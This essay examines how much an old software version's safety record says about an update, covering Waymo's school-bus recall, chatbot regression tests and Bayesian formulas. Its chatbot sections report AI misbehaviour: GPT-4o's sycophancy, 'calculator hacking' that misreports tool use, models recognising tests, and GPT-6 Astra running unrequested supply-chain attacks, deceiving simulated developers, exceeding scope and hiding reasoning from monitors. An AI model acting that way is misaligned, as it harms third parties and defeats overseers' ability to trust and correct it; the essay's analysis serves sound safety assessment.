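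A comparison with the old release also misses any fault that both releases share. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it couldn't safely cross. The recall that followed covered the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. If every earlier release handled floods equally badly, a regression test would have found no change. To catch a shared fault, a developer needs a separate standard, such as a reference driver or a rule that the car must never enter deep water.

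Engineers can also tune the software to the tests. Waymo can run its library on individual changes during development, before choosing a release candidate. This catches mistakes early, but repeated adjustments can lead to the pesticide paradox described earlier, which makes the score a weaker guide to situations outside the library.

Changing the scenarios for every release would reduce this problem, but Kusano and colleagues point out that it would make releases harder to compare. A developer could keep one fixed set of scenarios for comparisons and have a separate team maintain a second set that the software's engineers never see.

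### The school-bus fault and its repair

A car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would pass a collision test. Waymo's criterion for traffic rules, which the company published three months before the August 20 release, should cover this case, but cars with that release still drove past stopped buses. The tests may have included too few scenarios close enough to the real encounters, or none. If a car failed at one bus in a thousand, 100 realistic tests would have a 90 percent chance of showing no failure.

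Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes an event on September 22, 2025, which the company found through its own monitoring. A car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove on before the bus had folded back its stop arm. The Austin school district found many more cases by checking video from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers hadn't reported any of them, and the district looked only after hearing about a similar incident in Atlanta.

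On November 5, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had updated the software to deal with the problem. The district replied on November 20 that it now knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports that five of them happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

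Some of those five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software, so they don't prove that the repair failed. The corrected release was dated November 5, but Waymo didn't finish installing it on all 3,067 affected vehicles until November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). A violation on December 1 is clearer evidence, because every car should have had the update by then. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) reports that the district concluded the changes "did not resolve the issue".

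That brought the district's count to 20. Koopman has counted at least 20 violations across at least two software updates. The district's records support the number of violations, but the number of updates is less certain because November 5 and November 17 may be the dates of two repairs, or the start and finish of one.

The updated software still seems to have been better than the release it replaced, although it hadn't solved the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports two dozen or more, with at least four since the November update. If the nine or ten weeks after the update included about seven weeks of school, the earlier pace would have produced ten or eleven violations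 in that time. A fall to four is unlikely to be chance, although the district may have found more cases later.

It's also unclear whether the August release introduced the problem. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before August 20, earlier software could also pass stopped buses, and comparing the July and August releases might have shown little difference.

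The violation on January 12, 2026, happened differently. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A scenario test that covered only the car's software would probably have counted the stop and the question as correct. To catch this failure, the test would have to include the assistants and what they see on their screens. An assessor should therefore check whether the whole service stops for buses, as well as whether the developer has fixed a particular bug.

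Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. When it agreed to the recall, a spokesperson told Community Impact (*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025) that the November update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". In January, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the violations had involved a collision. He added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

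Human drivers often break this law too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. But people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does, so comparing the two requires the number of violations per encounter. And even if Waymo's cars do better than people, a new release could still be worse than the last one.

Waymo's later statement that its cars had received no citations since March 2026 is stronger evidence of improvement. At the old pace of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in 20 weeks of school. But NHTSA also counts incidents that didn't lead to a citation. The agency's latest inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It will check the repair and look into what caused the later incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School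 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the repair, but that period was much longer than the few months between the August release and the repair, so the rate may still have fallen. The total count isn't public either.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident, the versions before and after every relevant change, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). If the agency can also match those encounters to versions, it can calculate violations per encounter for each release and see whether the repair worked.

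## Test a new chatbot model against the old one

Chatbot developers can compare two models much more easily than robotaxi companies can compare two driving releases. The developers can ask both models the same thousands of questions in a day, and a bad answer in a test normally harms nobody. But they can miss new failures if they look only at the average score.

### Negative flips

Suppose a developer asks both models the same 1,000 questions. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920, so average accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent. Matching the answers question by question might give this result:

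| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Researchers call the 30 answers that went from right to wrong negative flips. They make up 3 percent of the total. Another 5 percent went from wrong to right, and the difference is the gain in accuracy:

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips = 5% − 3% = 2%

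If the old model answers 90 percent of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 92 percent, there could be anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. To find the actual number, the developer has to compare the two models' answers to each question.

Negative flips can do more harm than an equal number of old mistakes. A company that has used a model for a year knows roughly where it goes wrong and has staff check those answers, but new mistakes may appear in answers the staff no longer check. The new mistakes may also fall mostly in one subject. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions ask for drug doses. If the old model got all 50 right and ten of the negative flips are among them, accuracy on doses has fallen from 100 to 80 percent even though the overall average has gone up. An assessor should then give the old record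 on doses much less weight.

Some flips are noise, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right, about 9 percent of its answers will flip from right to wrong between two runs. So the developer also needs to compare two runs of the old model, much as Waymo reran the same software to see how much its simulator scores varied.

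### Fixed tests, red teams and live comparisons

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran on new ChatGPT models at the time. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Separate safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track its progress than to block a launch.

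OpenAI also used red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models or when a new feature looked risky. For a fair comparison, they must try equally hard with both models. If they only retry the requests that worked on the old model, the new one has an advantage, because its developer may have trained it to refuse those requests.

Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking with each new model, looking for problems the automated tests had missed. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while others kept the old one. Both groups used the chatbot during the same weeks, which removes some of the doubt in before-and-after comparisons such as Tesla's. But OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use, and people can give a thumbs-up to a harmful answer.

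Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures also requires a very large A/B test. If a failure rate doubles from p to 2p, the test needs about 24/p conversations per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a failure that initially occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that is about 2.4 million conversations per group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

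By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers often tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model and tested that. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and higher-rated answers become more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

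OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first account, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. An assessor should therefore be wary of a developer that concludes a combination of changes is harmless because each change is harmless on its own.

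The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but none of its release tests measured it. The model's sycophancy may have improved its A/B results, because people who enjoy flattery give good ratings. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style and said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it released the model.

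The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI says the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Tests built around malicious users could easily miss this, because the request doesn't threaten anyone else and the answer sounds supportive.

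By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's standing instructions, or system prompt, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The old safety record applies almost in full after a rollback, unlike after most other updates, because the restored version produced that record.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to give more weight to staff trials, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. One of its lessons was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Koopman and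 colleagues had written nearly the same thing about software changes six years earlier.

The new sycophancy tests should make the same fault less likely to return, but they cover a fault users had already found. To find other faults before release, a developer needs to test the model on a wider range of realistic conversations than its staff are likely to invent.

### Replaying past conversations

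The old model's record is one source of realistic conversations for testing the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took people's conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The researchers used the share of bad answers to forecast the failure rate after release, and later compared the forecast with the real rate.

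*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had updated its method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

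When a failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. An older OpenAI test uses real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and covers only forbidden content, such as some sexual material. For those categories, it predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92 percent for replay.

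The way developers choose such prompts may partly explain the poor result. Suppose each of a million prompts has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the developer keeps the 1,000 or so that went wrong. If the developer ran those prompts through the old model again, it would fail on only about one. A new model that also failed once would appear to have fixed nearly a thousand faults.

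As a baseline, the researchers also tested full carry-over, the assumption that each of GPT-5.4's failure rates would equal its predecessor's. Replay was no more accurate than that assumption overall, because many of the rates had changed little. But 11 of the 20 rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and replay gave the better forecast for eight of those 11. Someone who carried over the old rates would have been clearly wrong about 11 kinds of misbehaviour and roughly right about the other nine, and could not have told which were which.

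Williams and colleagues report failure rates for each category. A category's rate may stay the same even though the new model fails in different conversations, perhaps more serious ones. The developer has the old model's answer to every message, so it could also use replay to count negative flips.

Like the cyclist in Waymo's driving logs, a user in a recorded conversation can't react to the new system. If the old model asked a worried user a question and the new one gives advice instead, the replay ends before the user responds to the advice. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may not hold for faults that build up over a long conversation. People may also ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one.

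Replay reveals little about very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a million replays, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 WildChat conversations, the researchers were right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would do better. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. An independent auditor could use this method as a rough check, but it would often miss a modest increase in a failure rate.

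Companies that build services on chatbot models can test a new model themselves before switching to it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its card-support chatbot in Brazil. A simulator plays customers who react to the chatbot's answers, and it makes up the bank records the chatbot requests. Nubank runs the old and new versions on the same mix of cases, and moves the new one to a live A/B test only if it meets a standard set beforehand. With one replacement model, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

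The simulated and real scores were closely correlated across four earlier versions, but that is a small sample, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Simulated customers can respond to a new answer, which people in recorded conversations can't, but they may leave out problems that real customers have. As with GPT-4o, the live results can also mislead, because a customer may leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

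### Models that recognise a test

Comparing test scores means assuming that the models will behave in use roughly as they did in the test. This assumption is doubtful if a model can recognise the test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

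A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless prompted. The researchers therefore also checked how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned how others might be overseeing or judging its work. The reasoning mentioned this in 62 to 76 percent of runs in tests of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to do so. The researchers work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In their main test, they had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research.

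Evaluation awareness can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose two models misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks and 10 percent of the tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. The old model recognises 20 percent of the tests, so it misbehaves in 8 percent of all tests. The new one recognises 80 percent, so it misbehaves in 2 percent. The new model's failure rate in testing is a quarter of the old one's, although both are equally likely to misbehave in real use. An assessor should check how often each model recognised the tests as well as how often it failed them.

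### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, produced conflicting results on whether it was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra before release in a simulated cybersecurity exercise and published its results on September 28. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, were switched off for the test.

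Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in none. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that many other programs use. Astra used false identities to deceive simulated developers and added malicious code to their projects. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out an attack on targets elsewhere.

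OpenAI had reported the opposite result from its own test, based on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond them in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none.

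Both results may be correct, because they come from different situations. OpenAI tested for a kind of failure it already knew about. If it also trained Astra to avoid that failure, the perfect score is like a robotaxi passing a test for a fault its engineers have just repaired. AISI also thinks information from past incidents is valuable for testing models, but it calls finding new kinds of failure an open technical problem.

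AISI's figures depend on skill as well as willingness, because a model needs skill to complete an attack. Astra is much more skilled than Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in another AISI test, a simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every run it finished and Sol never succeeded. Part of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent may therefore reflect greater skill. The rise matters either way, because a successful attack usually does more damage than a failed one.

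Other conditions make it hard to predict real behaviour from the 29.2 percent. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have recognised the simulation. It might then have behaved better than it would in real use, or worse if it concluded that an attack would hurt nobody.

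The evidence from more ordinary work mostly favours Astra. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, gives the numbers as 34 and 73. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

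Misbehaviour is also harder to detect in Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its reasoning and actions reveal less about whether it is misbehaving. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If the monitors caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

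Other recent OpenAI models have also done worse than their predecessors on some safety measures. In OpenAI's pre-release tests on simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users hadn't asked for, though it still did so rarely.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness". It fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

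NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in those tests and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The improvement and the decline may be connected, because a model that keeps working on a difficult task has more opportunities to exceed its authority. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says OpenAI will keep the base model and train it further.

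OpenAI's own comparison showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less safe than the old model. Many customers would probably have expected it to be at least as safe, because a change from 6 to 6.1 sounds minor. OpenAI acted on the result, whereas in April 2025 it had released GPT-4o's update despite its testers' unease. The press accounts don't give failure rates, so it isn't clear how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was or how close it came to meeting the standard.

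### The same weights on different servers

The worst forecast in the replay study was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. It still behaved differently in the replay than in ChatGPT, and this accounted for most of their largest errors. They suspect the main cause was that their tests ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's. Without such differences, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They say they have since corrected the problem.

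ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week under a single model name. For the median category, this variation was greater than the difference between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people were asking may partly explain this.

The problems with Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 came from three faults in how the company ran its models. According to Anthropic's account that September, a routing error that began on August 5 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. The error affected less than 1 percent of requests at first, but reached 16 percent in the worst hour after Anthropic changed how it distributed work among its servers. On August 25, a wrong setting on one type of chip began putting stray characters, such as Thai script, into some English answers. At about the same time, a code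 change exposed an error in the software that prepares programs for those chips, and the model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also affected different models and servers at different times. A developer that ran its tests only after training a new model would have had no reason to run them that August.

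A developer can check for such faults by sending a fixed set of questions through the live service every day, on each type of chip, and comparing the failure rates with those at release. A customer who uses a snapshot can run much the same test, but usually can't choose which servers handle the questions. An assessor who gets test results from a developer should ask whether the model was tested with the same software and settings that its users will get.

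## Calculate how much of the old record counts

Test results help an assessor judge whether a new version is likely to be no worse than the old one. The assessor then has to use that judgement to calculate how many of the old miles to count. The simplest method is to multiply the old miles by a fixed fraction, but nobody has a good way of choosing the fraction.

### A fixed discount

If an assessor counts a fraction a of the old miles, then

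counted miles = a × old miles + new miles

Setting a to 0 is a reset, and setting it to 1 is full carry-over. Statisticians call this kind of weighting a "power prior". *From priors to performance* (2026) describes it as raising the likelihood of the old data to the power a. The likelihood is the chance of seeing those data at a given failure rate x, which is (1 − x)ⁿ for n miles without a failure. Raising this to the power a gives (1 − x)^(a × n), as if the cars had driven a × n miles without a failure.

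The result depends heavily on a. In the earlier example of 275 million old miles and two million new ones, the upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles is 1.08 if a is 1, 1.20 if a is 0.9, 2.2 at 0.5, 10 at 0.1 and 150 at 0. The formula gives no reason to prefer any of these values of a. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) calls the choice of a the method's "open question". It proposes a rule under which fully compatible old data count in full, but an assessor of an updated car doesn't yet know whether the old data are compatible.

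Some methods, called dynamic borrowing, use the data to help set a. This can work if both records contain enough failures to compare, but they usually don't contain enough deaths. A new version with ten times the human death rate would still have an 80 percent chance of driving two million miles without killing anyone, so its record would probably look as clean as the old one.

A fixed discount also lets the credit for old miles grow without limit. Even if a is only 0.01, 27.5 billion old miles count as 275 million. But if the update introduced a serious fault, no amount of driving before the update could have revealed it.

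### Confidence in a single version

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few beliefs about the software that the assessor can defend. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the driving begins. Assessors seldom have evidence for so much detail, and many choose a distribution because it makes the mathematics easy. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a record contains few or no failures, the answer depends strongly on that choice. They instead consider every distribution that fits the assessor's few beliefs and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

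For a single version, the calculation uses three quantities:

- ε (epsilon), the engineering goal, which is the failure rate the developers tried to achieve
- θ (theta), the assessor's confidence, before any driving on public roads, that the version meets this goal
- p, the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out

In the main example, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the human rate in 2013. The goal ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of that rate, and θ is 90 percent.

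In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the failure rate has probability θ of being exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and is otherwise just above p. A car that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to tell from a safe one, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the requirement are

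odds = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ ≈ θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. So e^((p − ε)n) has to reach 19/9, which takes about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The 95 percent here is the assessor's probability that the death rate is below p, unlike the 95 percent in the 3/n rule.

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from θ. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident that the car meets the goal, the same formula requires 476 million miles. A θ of 90 percent means being nearly sure, before the road tests, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a relatively simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional methods, on simulation, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned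 out to have no safety faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) also uses the record of earlier systems built by the same process. An assessor with only a retrained neural network to go on would struggle to justify 90 percent.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes two-point distributions like this one as cautious readings of the evidence that are consistent with the assessor's beliefs, so the distribution shouldn't be taken as what the assessor actually believes. The worst case also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst case for one question, such as the average failure rate, to answer another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

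### Adding the new version

For an update, the assessor also needs φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven n_old miles and the new one n_new, all without a death, and θ describes confidence in the old version only. The worst case now has three possibilities:

- both versions have a death rate of exactly ε, with probability φ + θ − 1
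- both have a rate just above p, with probability 1 − θ
- the old version is almost perfect and the new one has a rate just above p, with probability 1 − φ

Multiplying each probability by the chance of the clean record gives three weights:

S = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_old + n_new)

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_old + n_new)

N = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_new)

The lowest confidence in the new version is then S / (S + B + N), or zero if φ is at most 1 − θ. The third weight uses zero for the old version's rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which makes no practical difference here.

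Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles, just enough for 95 percent confidence in that version. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to reach the same confidence. The last column uses Waymo's 2026 pace of 3.85 million miles a week.

| φ | New miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 5 weeks |
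| 0.95 | 72 million | 19 weeks |
| 0.9 | 117 million | 30 weeks |
| 0.8 | 177 million | 46 weeks |

Zhao and colleagues give results for 1, 0.99 and 0.8. They put the last at around 170 million miles, though their formula gives 177 million. A 1 percent doubt about the update changes the result by 19 million miles, more than a release would collect in 16 days, the average time a Tesla release stays in use.

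When φ is 95 percent or less, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed with no earlier record. The task is harder despite the old version's long safe record and a favourable opinion of the update. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with a direct 90 percent belief that the old version met the goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the indirect belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

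An assessor who can defend the 90 percent belief for both versions should use it for both. Salako and colleagues give a formula for this case, which reduces the new miles from 72 million to 47 million when φ is 95 percent. This reduction makes it worth checking after an update whether the evidence behind θ, such as the verification of the safety monitor, still applies.

These results also show why no fixed discount would work. At a φ of 99 percent, 69 million old miles reduce the number of new miles needed by 50 million compared with testing the new version from scratch, which is equivalent to setting a to 0.73. At 90 percent, the old miles don't reduce the number needed at all, and a would have to be negative to give the same answer.

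The formulas assume that nobody has died. One death makes a large difference even for a single version. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor with a θ of 90 percent would need 3.9 billion miles for 95 percent confidence in a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely would require 1.15 billion. Salako and colleagues leave failures in the old version to future research. They note that engineers usually repair critical software after a failure and assess it again, but the failure may cast doubt on the beliefs used in the first assessment.

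### Why more old miles can lower confidence

Confidence in the new version doesn't always rise with the old version's mileage. The next table shows the confidence before the new version has driven at all, calculated with the same formula and θ again at 90 percent.

| Old miles without a death | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 70% |
| 69 million | 95% | 94% | 74% |
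| 500 million | More than 99.9% | 99% | 77% |
| 10 billion | More than 99.9% | 97% | 54% |
| 50 billion | More than 99.9% | 28% | 1% |

At first, the old miles raise confidence in the new version because they make it less likely that both versions are just above p. Such cars would probably have killed someone. By 500 million miles, this possibility has almost disappeared. The remaining possibilities are that both versions meet the goal, or that an almost perfect old version was followed by a bad new one.

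More old miles then make the second of these more likely. A car that exactly meets the goal has only a 34 percent chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, while an almost perfect car is nearly certain to do so. With φ at 80 percent, the odds in favour of the new version start at 0.7 to 0.2. Multiplying the 0.7 by 0.34 reduces them to about 0.24 to 0.2, a probability of 54 percent. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case.

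Waymo would need about 50 years at its 2026 pace to drive 10 billion miles, so this drop in confidence is unlikely to affect claims about its death rate soon. The drop comes after fewer miles for more common events. If ε and p were both a hundred times higher, 100 million old miles would have the same effect as 10 billion in the table. Salako and colleagues, using slightly different figures and a φ of 95 percent, found that confidence peaked at between 460 million and 530 million runs of the old version.

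Salako and colleagues point out that none of the stated beliefs rules out an excellent old version making a bad new one likely, though they expect readers to object. Few assessors would believe it, but a φ of 80 percent is an average over all the rates the old version might have, so the 20 percent of doubt could all belong to the cases in which the old version was excellent. That would make sense if φ came from a general comparison of releases, as in the earlier example of releases with one or three crashes per million miles.

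If the result looks absurd, Salako and colleagues advise going back to the evidence. The assessor may have left out something they know about the update, or translated the evidence into the wrong mathematical belief. But the strange distribution may be an extreme form of a plausible one, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to try several beliefs and keep the one that gives the best answer.

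### The ceiling on what the old record can add

The problem disappears if the assessor can defend the stronger belief that, whatever the old version's true failure rate was, the new version is no worse with probability φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call this "unconditional improvement" in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. A repair or an added safety monitor may qualify if a proper analysis shows that the new version is safer.

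More safe driving by the old version then never reduces confidence in the new one, but there is a limit to how far it can help. As the old record grows without end, the lowest confidence in the new version after n new miles without a death approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Before the new version has driven, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that an update did no harm can't be more than 90 percent confident in the new version based on the old record alone, no matter how far the old version drove without a death.

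The formula for the new version is the same as the one for a single version, with φ in place of θ. An unlimited old record is therefore worth exactly as much as a direct belief, held with confidence φ, that the new version meets the engineering goal. The new miles needed for 95 percent confidence are

n ≈ ln[19(1 − φ) / φ] / (p − ε)

With the same ε and p as before, this gives 144 million miles if φ is 80 percent, 69 million if φ is 90 percent, and none if φ is 95 percent.

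How much the old record reduces the miles needed depends on how confident the assessor would be without it. With a direct confidence θ of 50 percent in the new version and no old record, the assessor would need 273 million miles. An unlimited record and a φ of 80 percent cut this to 144 million. But if θ is already 90 percent, a φ of 90 percent doesn't reduce the miles at all. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues focus on cases in which φ is higher than θ, which they expect to be common because an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, while systems based on machine learning quite often fail more than their developers want.

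The researchers point out that if φ is at least as high as the confidence a regulator requires, the regulator could in theory accept the new version without any new driving. The decision would then rest on a single judgement about the update. An error in φ, which might otherwise lead to some extra testing, would put an untested version on the road.

The result also has practical limits. It applies to an endless old record and a single change, and the paper doesn't give the exact answer for a finite record. Many updates to self-driving cars also aim to improve performance, for example by making the car less hesitant, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) covers a related case, in which the assessor has some prior confidence that the software has no faults.

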